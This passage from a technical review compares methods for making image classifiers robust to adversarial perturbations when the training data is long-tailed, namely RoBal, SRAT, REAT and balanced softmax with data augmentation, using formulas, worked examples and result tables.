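The control is less informative about trucks. The long-tailed set has 100 truck images and the small balanced set has 1,400, so the lower accuracy on trucks could come from bias against them or from having fewer images. Some of it must come from bias, since RoBal made accuracy more even across classes using the same 100 images. Training on a balanced dataset with 100 images of every class would have shown how robust a network can be on trucks with few examples but no class imbalance.

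## Losses and attacks redesigned for rare classes (2021 to 2023)

Most standard remedies moved decision boundaries towards the common classes, so models classified more rare-class images correctly, but an attack could easily overturn those predictions. Between 2021 and 2023, researchers redesigned the last layer, the loss and the attack itself to make the predictions more robust. Wu and colleagues built on their comparison of remedies to develop RoBal, which classifies images by angle and sets a separate margin for each pair of classes. Separable Reweighted Adversarial Training (SRAT), also from 2021, combines reweighting with a term that moves the features of different classes apart. In 2023, Li and colleagues proposed Re-balancing Adversarial Training (REAT), which has a similar term for the rare classes and also reweights the attack.

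### RoBal's cosine classifier

An ordinary last layer computes the logit of class i from the image's features f and the class's weight vector W_i:

z_i = ‖W_i‖ · ‖f‖ · cos θ_i + b_i

Here ‖·‖ is the length of a vector, θ_i is the angle between the two vectors, and b_i is a constant for the class. Wu and colleagues noted that in a network trained on long-tailed data, the weight vectors get shorter from the common classes to the rare ones, which biases the boundaries against the rare classes. The length of the feature vector also seemed to matter, because successful attacks tended to lengthen it more than failed ones did.

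If the constants b_i are zero, lengthening f multiplies every z_i by the same factor, so the ranking of the classes stays the same. Length can change the answer only when the constants differ, and logit adjustment makes them differ. The earlier picture has a logit of 2 for truck and 5 for aeroplane. The correction favours trucks by 3.9, so the answer is "truck" by a margin of 0.9. If an attack makes the feature vector 1.5 times as long without turning it, the logits become 3 and 7.5, the gap of 4.5 exceeds the correction, and the answer changes to "aeroplane". Shifting the boundaries of an ordinary last layer therefore gives an attacker an extra way to succeed. How often attacks work this way is less clear, because a perturbation that changes the features a lot could both lengthen and turn them.

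RoBal removes this possibility by dividing both vectors by their lengths. The logit becomes s · cos θ_i, with s = 10, so it always lies between −10 and 10 and depends only on the angle. (In practice, Wu and colleagues add a small constant to the length of W_i before dividing, because this worked slightly better.)

### A margin for each pair of classes

For an image of class y, RoBal's training loss is

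L_1 = log( 1 + Σ_(i≠y) e^( s (cos θ_i − cos θ_y + m_yi) ) )

This is cross-entropy with a margin m_yi between the correct class y and each wrong class i. The loss becomes small only when cos θ_y exceeds cos θ_i by clearly more than the margin, which is

m_yi = (τ_b/s) log(n_i/n_y) + (τ_m/s) log(n_y/n_min) + m_0

where n_min is the size of the smallest class. The part with τ_b is the balanced softmax offset, written as a margin. It is positive when a rare class has to beat a common one and negative in the opposite case. With a negative margin, an aeroplane image can have a small loss even if its features point more towards "truck" than towards "aeroplane", and Wu and colleagues worried that the network would learn poor features for the common classes. The part with τ_m gives the common classes some of their margin back, and m_0 adds the same amount for every pair.

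The table works this out for trucks (100 images) and aeroplanes (5,000 images), with s = 10, τ_b = 1.5, τ_m = 0.3 and m_0 = 0.1:

| Part of the margin | Truck image against "aeroplane" | Aeroplane image against "truck" |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, τ_b | 0.59 | −0.59 |
| Class-wise, τ_m | 0 | 0.12 |
| Uniform, m_0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Total | 0.69 | −0.37 |

For a truck image, the truck cosine has to exceed the aeroplane cosine by 0.69 to meet the margin, while for an aeroplane image, the aeroplane cosine can be 0.37 below the truck cosine. The pairwise parts cancel when added, so alone they move the boundary between the two classes without creating a gap. The other two parts add up to 0.32, and this total pushes the classes apart. It has the same role as the sum γ_1 + γ_2, which Cao and colleagues had to treat as fixed in their derivation.

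### The test-time shift and the consistency term

The margins apply only during training. At test time, RoBal can correct for class size by choosing the class with the largest value of

s · cos θ_i − τ_p log(n_i/N)

where N is the total number of training images. This is logit adjustment after training, applied to cosine logits. It replaces the class-dependent margins and does not need to be combined with them. Wu and colleagues recommend either τ_b − τ_m = 1.2 during training or equal margins during training and τ_p = 1.5 afterwards.

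The full loss also has a consistency term in the manner of TRADES:

L = L_1(x + δ, y) + α · KL( p(·|x + δ) ‖ p(·|x) )

with α = 6 for CIFAR-10-LT. TRADES applies the label to the clean image, whereas RoBal applies it to the perturbed one. A network that calls a truck a car before and after the attack therefore has a low consistency term but a high L_1 on the very image that the attack produced.

Li and colleagues later added balanced softmax to TRADES, but training did not converge. They suspected that the gradients of the two terms point in opposite directions. However, RoBal also combines a class-size offset with a KL term and trains without trouble, so the two are compatible in at least some forms. Its bounded logits and its use of the perturbed image in L_1 may both help.

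The attack that creates δ during training maximises plain cross-entropy on the cosine outputs, without margins. Wu and colleagues describe these outputs as the direct outputs of the cosine operation. If that means the factor s is missing, the logits lie between −1 and 1, and the direction towards one wrong class can have at most e², or about 7.4, times the weight of the direction towards another. The training attack would then average the directions, a problem that Wu and colleagues had identified in other methods.

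### RoBal's results

On CIFAR-10-LT at a ratio of 50, RoBal with the margins worked out above reached 74.51% clean accuracy and 32.04% under AutoAttack. Plain adversarial training had reached 62.33% and 28.15%. Of the five defences for balanced data that Wu and colleagues tested, TRADES was the most robust at 28.94%, but its clean accuracy was only 54.29%. In a separate comparison across imbalance ratios, the figures for clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack were:

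| Imbalance ratio | Plain adversarial training | TRADES | RoBal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 79.45 / 35.51 | 72.92 / 37.33 | 81.20 / 38.90 |
| 20 | 74.09 / 32.02 | 65.17 / 33.06 | 78.49 / 37.58 |
| 50 | 62.33 / 28.15 | 54.29 / 28.94 | 73.93 / 32.70 |
| 100 | 56.72 / 25.97 | 45.67 / 25.93 | 68.07 / 28.97 |

RoBal's advantage in clean accuracy over plain adversarial training grew from 1.8 points at an imbalance ratio of 10 to more than 11 points at ratios of 50 and 100. Its advantage in robust accuracy rose from 3.4 points at a ratio of 10 to a peak of 5.6 points at a ratio of 20, then fell to 3.0 points at a ratio of 100. Even though RoBal was designed for imbalanced data, it recovered clean accuracy more easily than robust accuracy when the imbalance was strong.

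The gains were smaller with 100 classes. On CIFAR-100-LT at an imbalance ratio of 10, RoBal and TRADES were about equally robust (18.69% and 18.68%), but RoBal had higher clean accuracy (50.38% compared with 43.71%). Wu and colleagues also tested RoBal on ImageNet-LT, a long-tailed set of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, using a budget of 2/255 and training with one-step attacks, which need less compute. RoBal raised clean accuracy from 25.64% to 30.02% and PGD accuracy from 14.59% to 17.67%. Only the gain in clean accuracy is reliable, because RoBal's cosine logits inflate PGD accuracy and Wu and colleagues gave no AutoAttack figures for this dataset.

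Their ablations on CIFAR-10-LT help to locate the source of the robust gain. In one of them, they used equal margins during training, varied the size of m_0, and then applied the test-time shift:

| Uniform margin m_0 | Clean, before the shift | Clean, after the shift | AutoAttack, before the shift | AutoAttack, after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.51 | 75.98 | 28.47 | 30.46 |
| 0.1 | 63.17 | 75.51 | 29.13 | 31.24 |
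| 0.2 | 60.60 | 74.83 | 29.04 | 32.04 |
| 0.3 | 56.59 | 71.31 | 28.63 | 31.28 |

With no margin, the shifted cosine network had 30.46% robust accuracy. An ordinary classifier with the same kind of shift had 30.45% in the table of remedies, so the cosine classifier made no measurable difference without a margin. A uniform margin of 0.2 raised robust accuracy to 32.04%, the same as with the full set of pairwise and class-wise margins, and clean accuracy was 0.3 points higher. The class-dependent margins therefore seem unnecessary if the test-time shift corrects for class size.

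The class-wise margin had a small effect. Raising τ_m from 0 to 0.3 increased robust accuracy from 31.79% to 32.04% and lowered boundary error by 0.8 points, but raising it to 0.6 reduced both clean and robust accuracy. The 0.25-point gain could easily be chance, since robust accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.45 points when *Revisiting Adversarial Training Under Long Tailed Distributions* repeated one training procedure five times on a smaller network.

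### Why extra weight on a rare class hurts the common one

The SRAT paper kept reweighting and examined why it works so badly with adversarial training. It trained networks on two classes, one common and one rare, and increased the weight on the rare class's loss. This hurt performance on the common class only slightly in ordinary training, but sharply in adversarial training. The paper attributed the difference to poor separability, meaning that the two classes lie close together relative to the spread within each class.

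A one-dimensional example shows how this could happen. Let each class follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, with the common class centred at −m and the rare class at +m. The classifier answers "rare" for any value above a threshold t. If the common class has K times as many examples and each rare example has weight w, the threshold that minimises the weighted error is

t = log(K/w) / (2m)

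An attacker who can move each point by ε will move rare points down and common points up. For the classifier, this is the same as bringing the two centres closer, to ±(m − ε), so adversarial training chooses its threshold for a smaller m. With a smaller m, the same change in weight moves the threshold further. The curves also overlap more, so each step of the threshold causes more errors.

With K = 50, centres at ±3 and an attack of size 2, the errors are:

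| Training and test | Weight on the rare class | Common-class error | Rare-class error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, centres at ±3 | 1 | 0.01% | 0.9% |
| Ordinary, centres at ±3 | 50 | 0.13% | 0.13% |
| Adversarial, centres at ±1 | 1 | 0.16% | 83% |
| Adversarial, centres at ±1 | 50 | 16% | 16% |

The rare class does far worse under attack when all examples count equally, and correcting this lowers the common class's accuracy by 16 points instead of a tenth of a point. Cao and colleagues had doubted reweighting, noting that weights stop affecting the final boundary when a model can separate its training classes perfectly. But perturbed classes overlap more, so the weights keep their effects, including the harmful ones.

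The example assumes that both classes have the same spread, that the boundary is a single point, and that the classifier knows both curves exactly. These assumptions are doubtful for real images, and the last one matters most. In the example, the extra weight lowers the average of the two errors under attack from 42% to 16%. Real networks gain much less. When Li and colleagues added effective-number weights to the weight update in adversarial training, clean accuracy rose from 51.28% to 55.26%, but accuracy under AutoAttack rose only from 27.71% to 28.26%. A network has to infer the shape of the truck class from 100 images, and a larger weight adds no new ones. Separability therefore explains the harm to the common class well, but it does not explain why the average improves so little.

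SRAT combines reweighting with a term that makes the features of different classes more separable. In the example, moving the centres under attack from ±1 to ±1.5 lowers the error on both classes from 16% to 7% at a weight of 50. The SRAT paper reports that the method was effective on several datasets. However, the benefit depends on the distance that remains after an attack. If a network spreads its features out by making them more sensitive to the image, an attack can also move them further, and the classes are no safer.

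### How REAT weights its attacks

Li and colleagues examined how a network classifies perturbed images during training. Its predictions were spread evenly over the ten classes when the data was balanced, but most went to the common classes when it was trained on CIFAR-10-LT. The network usually classified attacked truck images as aeroplanes or another common class, and it rarely classified other attacked images as trucks. Li and colleagues wanted to even out the predictions so that the network would learn more about the rare classes.

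To do this, REAT reuses the effective number of samples from Cui and colleagues but counts predictions instead of training images. Let n_i be the number of perturbed images that the network classified as class i in the previous epoch, and N_i the class's number of training images. The effective number is

E_i = (1 − β_i^(n_i)) / (1 − β_i), with β_i = (N_i − 1)/N_i

and the weight of class i, for C classes, is

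w_i = C / ( E_i · Σ_j 1/E_j )

The attack then maximises w_i times the ordinary cross-entropy loss. The first epoch has no earlier predictions to count, so N_i replaces n_i. At an imbalance ratio of 50, the truck's weight is then about 50 times the aeroplane's. If the network later classifies 8,000 perturbed images as aeroplanes and 10 as trucks, the effective numbers are about 3,990 and 9.6, and the truck's weight rises to about 420 times the aeroplane's.

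This approach treats an attack as drawing a new sample from the neighbourhood of a clean image, so another perturbed image adds little to a class that already has many. It also assumes that the number of perturbed images in each class changes little from one epoch to the next.

The formula cannot have the intended effect with PGD, because a class weight does not change the sign of an image's gradient. To steer an attack towards "truck", a method would have to change the probabilities p_i inside the gradient, which determine how much each wrong class counts relative to the others.

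Li and colleagues nevertheless reported a fivefold increase in the number of perturbed images classified as rare classes when they combined their weighting with a long-tailed loss. Balanced softmax is a likely cause, since it raises the logits of rare classes whether or not the attack is weighted. Li and colleagues also found that the perturbed versions of a rare image differed more from one epoch to the next with the weighting than without it. The published formula does not explain this, but the two networks may have differed in some other way, or the code may differ from the formula.

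### REAT's penalty on features

The other part of REAT acts on the features just before the last layer. Li and colleagues found that after training on long-tailed data, the common classes took up more of the feature space than the rare ones. Their penalty, TAIL, moves the features of rare classes away from those of the other classes.

It first turns each image's features into positive numbers that add up to 1, using the softmax function, so that the overall scale of the features matters less. It then compares every rare-class image i in a training batch with every image j in the same batch. For B images, S of them from rare classes, the penalty is

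R = −(1/(S·B)) Σ_i Σ_j σ_ij (ω_i + ω_j) KL(f_j ‖ f_i)

with σ_ij = 1 for two images of different classes and −1 for two images of the same class. Minimising R increases the divergence between classes and decreases it within a rare class. The factor ω for a class is √(N/N_i), where N is the total number of training images.

At an imbalance ratio of 50, ω is about 11.8 for trucks, 9.5 for ships and 1.7 for aeroplanes. The factor is 21.4 for a truck and a ship, and 13.5 for a truck and an aeroplane, so the penalty is strongest between two rare classes. Li and colleagues count the last four classes of CIFAR-10-LT (frogs, horses, ships and trucks) as rare. A batch of 128 images contains about eight images from these classes and, on average, only one truck. Most comparisons for a truck image are therefore with other classes, so the penalty mainly pushes trucks away from those classes and can rarely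 pull them together.

This is close to SRAT's aim, with the emphasis on rare classes, and it has the same weakness. A larger divergence between the features of trucks and aeroplanes protects trucks only if the attack cannot change the features by a correspondingly larger amount. KL divergence also has no upper limit, so the classification loss has to keep training from increasing the separation beyond what helps classification.

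### The bound on robust risk

Li and colleagues justified both parts with a lower bound on robust risk, the expected share of images that an attack can make the network misclassify. Let x_ij be the j-th image of class i and F(x) the predicted class. Let g(x) be a permitted perturbation of x that changes the prediction whenever one exists. An expression in braces counts as 1 if it is true and 0 otherwise. The bound is

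R_rob ≥ (1/C) Σ_i Σ_j ( {F(x_ij) ≠ i} + {F(g(x_ij)) ≠ F(x_ij)} )

This is false as stated. The left side is a share, so it can't exceed 1. The right side adds up errors without dividing by the number of images, so with ten classes it exceeds 1 once the network makes 11 errors among the 14,000 images of CIFAR-10-LT.

Dividing each class's errors by n_i would fix the scale, but some images would still be counted twice. An image appears in both terms if the network misclassifies the clean version and an attack can change that prediction. Zhang and colleagues' identity avoids this by including only correctly classified images in the boundary error.

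The last step of the proof contains a further mistake. It replaces each class's share of the data with 1/C, citing Chebyshev's inequality. Li and colleagues assume that larger classes have lower risk. Under that assumption, the inequality gives the opposite result, that the plain average over classes is an upper bound on the weighted risk, because weighting by class size puts most of the weight on the classes that do well. If aeroplanes have a robust error of 20% and trucks 90%, and there are 50 times as many aeroplanes, the weighted risk is 21%, while the plain average is 55%.

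This reversed inequality shows that robust error can look low on long-tailed training data while being high on a balanced test set, but it does not support REAT's design. Applying Zhang and colleagues' identity to each class already shows that robust error consists of clean errors and correct answers that the attack overturns. Neither quantity depends on which wrong class an attack leads to or how much of the feature space a class occupies, so the evidence for REAT has to come from the experiments.

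### REAT's ablations and results

Li and colleagues used an 18-layer network, trained it three times for each setting, and kept the version from each run that was most robust on the test set. Choosing on the test set makes all their figures slightly optimistic. On CIFAR-10-LT at a ratio of 50, they built up the method from balanced softmax. The standard error follows each figure:

| Training method | Clean | AutoAttack |
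|---|---|---|
| Balanced softmax | 66.99 ± 0.17 | 31.15 ± 0.49 |
| With weighted attacks | 67.46 ± 0.65 | 31.68 ± 0.33 |
| With weighted attacks and the feature penalty | 67.33 ± 0.45 | 32.08 ± 0.12 |

The weighted attacks raised robust accuracy by 0.5 points, about the same as the uncertainty in the comparison, so the weights may have had no effect. The whole method gained 0.9 points, a little less than twice the uncertainty. Since the weights should not affect PGD, the penalty is the more likely source of any real gain, but Li and colleagues did not test the penalty with unweighted attacks.

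Robust accuracy also rose when REAT was combined with three other rebalanced losses in the weight update. The gains were 0.2 points each with the focal loss and class-dependent margins, and 0.4 points with effective-number weights, but none of the three was larger than its uncertainty.

The next table gives clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack at four imbalance ratios. The last column is for ordinary adversarial training on a small balanced set with the same total number of images:

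| Imbalance ratio | Balanced softmax | RoBal | REAT | Small balanced set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75.27 / 38.81 | 75.33 / 39.30 | 75.20 / 39.25 | 77.12 / 41.50 |
| 20 | 72.31 / 36.18 | 71.92 / 36.17 | 72.73 / 36.53 | 75.61 / 40.01 |
| 50 | 66.99 / 31.15 | 66.08 / 31.14 | 67.33 / 32.08 | 72.98 / 37.75 |
| 100 | 62.70 / 28.60 | 60.11 / 28.64 | 63.92 / 28.90 | 72.83 / 37.24 |

RoBal was no more robust than balanced softmax at imbalance ratios of 20 and above. REAT was more robust than balanced softmax at every ratio, but by less than half a point except at 50. At a ratio of 100, training with balanced softmax was 8.6 points less robust than training on the small balanced set, and REAT narrowed that gap by 0.3 points. Li and colleagues treat the small balanced set as an upper bound for methods that train on long-tailed data. This bound is demanding because, at a ratio of 100, the balanced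 set contains more than ten times as many truck images as the long-tailed set.

On CIFAR-100-LT, RoBal was slightly more robust than REAT at imbalance ratios of 10 and 20 and slightly less robust at 50. REAT's clean accuracy was 2 to 3 points higher than RoBal's at all three ratios, but this advantage doesn't come from REAT's additions, because balanced softmax had almost the same clean accuracy as REAT.

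Li and colleagues also tested REAT on a long-tailed version of Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs, with 500 images in the largest class and 5 in the smallest. With a budget of 2/255, REAT raised clean accuracy from 40.29% to 43.09% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 28.73% to 30.74%. Robust accuracy rose more than on CIFAR-10-LT, but they do not say whether the baseline used balanced softmax. If it used plain cross-entropy, balanced softmax could account for the whole difference.

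The advantage was less consistent against attacks that limit the overall length of a perturbation rather than the change to each pixel. Against a 100-step PGD attack of this kind, REAT was 0.7 points more accurate than balanced softmax at a ratio of 50, but 0.1 points less accurate at 10 and 0.3 points less accurate at 100. REAT also took longer to train. On CIFAR-10-LT at a ratio of 50, an epoch took 54 seconds with REAT, 46 with balanced softmax and 50 with RoBal. On CIFAR-100-LT at a ratio of 20, an epoch took 75 seconds with REAT and 53 with balanced softmax.

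These averages could hide changes in the rare classes. Li and colleagues plotted accuracy by class and found that REAT's main advantage over RoBal was in the middle classes. They thought that RoBal concentrated on the common and rare classes and neglected the middle ones, because the network assigned fewer perturbed images to the middle classes during training. RoBal's margins change steadily with the logarithm of class size, so they do not single out the middle classes. *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025) argues that balanced softmax is not enough to make rare classes robust, because it sets their importance only by the number of images. It also argues that earlier work had not analysed the rare classes' loss of robustness in depth.

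An independent comparison found even smaller differences between the methods. *Revisiting Adversarial Training Under Long Tailed Distributions* retrained RoBal and REAT with nearly the same settings as its own balanced softmax network, again using 18-layer networks and an imbalance ratio of 50. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 31.26% for RoBal, 31.77% for REAT and 31.78% for balanced softmax alone.

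## Balanced softmax alone, and data augmentation (2022 to 2024)

In Wu and colleagues' own experiments, RoBal was only 1.5 points more robust under AutoAttack than an ordinary classifier with the class-size bias, and the two had almost the same clean accuracy. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training Under Long Tailed Distributions*, Xinli Yue and colleagues examined whether the rest of RoBal was worth keeping and concluded that balanced softmax alone did as well. They also found that data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images, improved robustness more than RoBal's other parts did. By then, researchers had also applied the class-size correction to training across many devices with different class mixes.

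### The ablation of RoBal

Yue and colleagues started from plain adversarial training and added RoBal's parts one after another. They used ResNet-18 (an 18-layer network), CIFAR-10-LT at an imbalance ratio of 50, and RoBal's training settings. They use the name AT-BSL for adversarial training with balanced softmax alone.

| Method | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | Seconds per epoch | Memory (MiB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
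| Plain adversarial training | 54.91 | 28.05 | 26.75 | 21.36 | 946 |
| AT-BSL | 70.21 | 31.91 | 29.48 | 21.00 | 946 |
| With a cosine classifier | 71.99 | 34.73 | 28.43 | 22.39 | 946 |
| With the consistency term as well | 69.31 | 34.87 | 28.64 | 38.91 | 1,722 |
| Full RoBal, with class-wise margins | 70.34 | 35.93 | 29.54 | 39.03 | 1,722 |

Balanced softmax raised clean accuracy by 15.3 points and accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.7 points. RoBal's other components added 0.1 points to each and nearly doubled the time and memory. With WideResNet-34-10, the larger network that Wu and colleagues had used, AT-BSL reached 30.21% under AutoAttack and RoBal reached 30.49%.

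Almost all the extra time and memory went to the consistency term, which also needs a pass through the network for each clean image. Training already includes five attack steps and one weight update, so that pass should add about a sixth to the training time. Li and colleagues had found RoBal only slightly slower than balanced softmax, so much of the slowdown here probably comes from the code. Memory use rises because the network has to keep its intermediate results for two versions of every image.

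The cosine classifier raised accuracy under PGD by 2.8 points and lowered it under AutoAttack by 1.1 points, as one would expect if its small logits weaken PGD. On CIFAR-100-LT, accuracy under AutoAttack fell more, from 16.35% to 13.14% with ResNet-18 and from 17.84% to 15.09% with the larger network, and accuracy under PGD also fell.

The cosine classifier may not be the only cause, because several rows of the table change more than one thing. The cosine row also introduces a uniform margin, and the consistency row raises τ_b, the factor on the class-size offset, from 1 to 1.5. Only the last step, adding class-wise margins, changes a single setting. It gained 0.9 points under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10-LT, but about 3.5 points with both networks on CIFAR-100-LT. The margins weaken the class-size correction for common classes, so they may have helped by offsetting a τ_b that was too high. The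 ablation is good evidence for dropping RoBal's additions as a group, but it does not show that each of them has no effect.

### The overfitting that a learning-rate schedule had hidden

Wu and colleagues reported results from the last of 80 epochs and wrote that they had not stopped training early. When Yue and colleagues ran the published code, test robustness stayed flat after epoch 60. This was odd, because adversarial training on full CIFAR-10 is known for robust overfitting, and less data should make it worse.

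The cause was the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update. According to the RoBal paper, it starts at 0.1 and drops by a factor of ten at epochs 60 and 70. The code instead divided it by ten at every epoch after the 60th and by a hundred at every epoch after the 75th, so it ended at about 10^−26. The weights have about seven significant digits in 32-bit arithmetic, and within roughly ten epochs the updates were too small to change them. The network from epoch 80 was therefore nearly the same as one from soon after epoch 60, so the schedule acted as early stopping.

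Under the paper's schedule, test robustness fell steadily after the first reduction. The next table compares each method's robustness under AutoAttack at its best and last epochs. Yue and colleagues chose the best epoch by test robustness under PGD, so the best-epoch figures are slightly optimistic.

| Method | ResNet-18, best | ResNet-18, last | WideResNet, best | WideResNet, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
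| Plain adversarial training | 25.76 | 24.23 | 27.07 | 24.94 |
| RoBal | 29.54 | 25.63 | 30.49 | 25.71 |
| REAT | 32.20 | 28.61 | 33.20 | 26.66 |
| AT-BSL | 31.78 | 26.97 | 32.80 | 26.45 |
| AT-BSL with augmentation | 34.24 | 33.44 | 37.15 | 35.11 |

AT-BSL lost about five to six points between its best and last epochs, while plain adversarial training lost about two. On the larger network, balanced softmax's advantage over plain adversarial training shrank from 5.7 points to 1.5. This may be because the offset matters less as the network memorises its training images. Once the truck logit is far above the others for every truck image, the loss is small with or without the offset. Plain adversarial training also had less robustness to lose on the rare classes.

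Wu and colleagues' last-epoch figures therefore reflect much less overfitting than the published schedule would have produced. This probably explains much of the gap between their 32.04% for RoBal on WideResNet-34-10 and the 25.71% in the table.

### Seven kinds of augmentation

Researchers already used data augmentation against robust overfitting on balanced data, so it was a natural remedy to try. Yue and colleagues augmented each image before attacking it. Augmenting after the attack would have disrupted the perturbation, and the network would have trained on a much weaker attack.

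They combined AT-BSL with seven augmentation techniques. MixUp blends two images and their labels, Cutout blanks out a square, and CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another. AugMix blends several altered copies of the same image. The other three choose from lists of simple transformations, such as rotation and changes in brightness. AutoAugment uses combinations found by an automated search, RandAugment applies randomly chosen transformations at a set strength, and TrivialAugment applies one random transformation at a random strength.

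| Augmentation | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.89 | 35.27 | 31.78 |
| MixUp | 65.82 | 38.05 | 32.92 |
| Cutout | 65.12 | 36.68 | 33.35 |
| CutMix | 64.54 | 37.86 | 32.83 |
| AugMix | 67.12 | 35.95 | 32.51 |
| TrivialAugment | 67.14 | 37.75 | 32.62 |
| AutoAugment | 71.63 | 37.78 | 33.69 |
| RandAugment | 70.86 | 37.94 | 34.24 |

(These runs used ResNet-18 and somewhat different training settings from the ablation, so the AT-BSL baseline is higher.)

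All seven techniques raised robust accuracy and reduced robust overfitting. The gains from AugMix, TrivialAugment, CutMix and MixUp were between 0.7 and 1.1 points, which is small given that the standard deviation between runs was about 0.45 points and two single runs can easily differ by a point. The evidence for RandAugment is much stronger, because average robust accuracy over five runs rose from 31.65% to 34.12%. Only AutoAugment and RandAugment also raised clean accuracy.

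Augmentation costs almost nothing. An epoch of AT-BSL took 22.37 seconds without RandAugment and 22.43 with it.

### Does variety explain the gain?

Yue and colleagues attributed the improvement to the network learning richer features from more diverse images. RandAugment is convenient for testing this because its list of 14 transformations can be shortened.

They first reduced the list to a single transformation and applied it to every training image. Only changing the contrast improved robustness. Three transformations did clear harm: solarising (inverting the bright pixels), autocontrast (stretching the range of brightness) and equalising (evening out the distribution of brightness). They then drew random subsets of the list, repeating each experiment five times, and robustness rose with the number of transformations. Finally, they removed the three harmful ones and added them back:

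| Transformations available | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 68.89 | 31.78 |
| The 11 others | 67.80 | 32.12 |
| The 11 and one of the three | 67.60 to 68.57 | 32.51 to 32.76 |
| The 11 and two of the three | 68.36 to 68.53 | 33.02 to 33.49 |
| All 14 | 70.86 | 34.24 |

Yue and colleagues took this as confirmation, since even transformations that hurt when used alone helped as part of a larger set. But the first 11 transformations together added only 0.3 points, which is within the noise, while the last three added 2.1. If variety is the cause, the number of transformations is a poor measure of variety. The last three may supply a kind of variation that the others lack.

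The same three transformations could also explain the results of the experiment with random subsets. A random set of seven contains all three about 10% of the time, and a set of 11 does so about 45% of the time. Robustness would therefore rise with the size of the set even if the other 11 transformations had no effect.

The harm that the three transformations did when used alone also has a simpler possible explanation. At a fixed strength, each one turns a given image into the same new image every time, so it adds no variety. The network also trains only on altered images but is tested on unaltered ones. Applying a transformation to only half of the training images would have shown how much of the harm came from this mismatch.

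Other augmentation schemes give the variety explanation little support. In Yue and colleagues' test, AT-BSL with no augmentation reached 31.78% accuracy under AutoAttack. IDBH, which Lin Li and Michael Spratling designed for adversarial training in 2023 with diversity as an explicit aim, reached 31.24%. CUDA, which adjusts the strength of augmentation for each class in long-tailed data, reached 31.49%. Neither scheme helped, though both differences are small enough to be chance.

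The results also depended on the training method and the network. Yue and colleagues added augmentation to nine methods on two datasets with two networks, and robustness rose in 28 of the 36 cases. It fell for five of the nine methods with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10-LT, the setting of their detailed experiments. Plain adversarial training with ResNet-18 gained 0.1 points of robust accuracy and lost 5 points of clean accuracy. With the larger network, it gained 4.6 points of robust accuracy and 3.8 of clean accuracy. They used RandAugment for ResNet-18 and AutoAugment for the larger network, but the two performed similarly with AT-BSL on ResNet-18. A small network may therefore lack the capacity to fit images that are both augmented and attacked.

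Without augmentation, REAT, which includes balanced softmax, is about as robust as AT-BSL. With RandAugment on ResNet-18, however, REAT lost 0.4 points while AT-BSL gained 2.5. Training time may partly explain the difference. When Yue and colleagues trained AT-BSL for 80 epochs instead of 100, RandAugment's benefit fell to 1.0 points. They suggested that a network needs longer to learn from more varied images.

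### Long tails or small datasets

Yue and colleagues contrast their result with balanced data, for which they cite three papers concluding that augmentation alone does not improve robustness. The contrast is less sharp than this suggests, because Li and Spratling's *Data Augmentation Alone Can Improve Adversarial Training* found, by Yue and colleagues' own account, that diversity improves both accuracy and robustness.

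Even if the contrast is real, the cause may be a shortage of data rather than imbalance. CIFAR-10-LT has only 14,000 images at an imbalance ratio of 50, and augmentation might help a small balanced dataset just as much. Wu and colleagues had built such a dataset, but Yue and colleagues did not test augmentation on one. They did find that augmentation raised robustness in 17 of 18 cases on CIFAR-100-LT, compared with 11 of 18 on CIFAR-10-LT. CIFAR-100-LT has fewer images per class, so this result points towards a shortage of data.

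The benefit does not clearly grow with imbalance. With ResNet-18, clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack were:

| Imbalance ratio | AT-BSL | AT-BSL with RandAugment | Gain under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 73.29 / 39.12 | 79.00 / 40.56 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 71.89 / 36.74 | 75.84 / 37.78 | 1.0 |
| 50 | 68.89 / 31.78 | 70.86 / 34.24 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 62.03 / 28.01 | 66.85 / 30.00 | 2.0 |

The gains are larger at the two higher imbalance ratios, but each result comes from a single run, and the differences between the gains are too small to establish a trend. At a ratio of 50, AT-BSL with RandAugment was still 3.5 points less robust than the network Li and colleagues trained on a balanced set of the same size.

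Generated images helped far more than altered ones. Yue and colleagues trained a diffusion model on CIFAR-10-LT and used it to generate 100,000 images of each class. With generated images making up 70% of the training data, AT-BSL reached 72.61% clean accuracy and 39.48% accuracy under AutoAttack. The second figure is 7.7 points higher than for AT-BSL without augmentation, and it exceeds the 37.75% that Li and colleagues had treated as an upper bound. The diffusion model had seen only 100 real trucks, so it could add little information about trucks beyond what was in the original data. The generated set was also balanced, and the experiment does not separate the benefit of balance from that of a million extra images.

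### How large the gain is

In Yue and colleagues' main result, AT-BSL with AutoAugment reached 37.15% accuracy under AutoAttack on WideResNet-34-10, compared with 30.49% for RoBal. Clean accuracy rose from 72.82% to 75.17%. AT-BSL without augmentation reached 32.80% under AutoAttack, so augmentation accounts for 4.35 of the 6.66 points gained.

The other 2.3 points probably come from training settings. Yue and colleagues trained AT-BSL with ten attack steps instead of RoBal's five, 100 epochs instead of 80, larger batches, and stronger weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero. On ResNet-18, retraining RoBal with these settings raised its robustness by 1.7 points, and tuning RoBal separately raised its robustness by 2.1 points, to 31.61%. The gain also depends on whose RoBal result is the baseline. It is 5.1 points over the 32.04% that Wu and colleagues reported.

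Augmentation helped AT-BSL in every setting of the ResNet-18 experiments. With batches of 64 images, RandAugment raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 32.67% to 33.78%, less than half the gain with batches of 128. Batch size had a larger effect than augmentation. Without augmentation, accuracy fell from 32.67% with batches of 64 to 28.15% with batches of 512. Increasing the number of attack steps in training from three to seven raised accuracy from 26.64% to 31.16%, and further steps made little difference.

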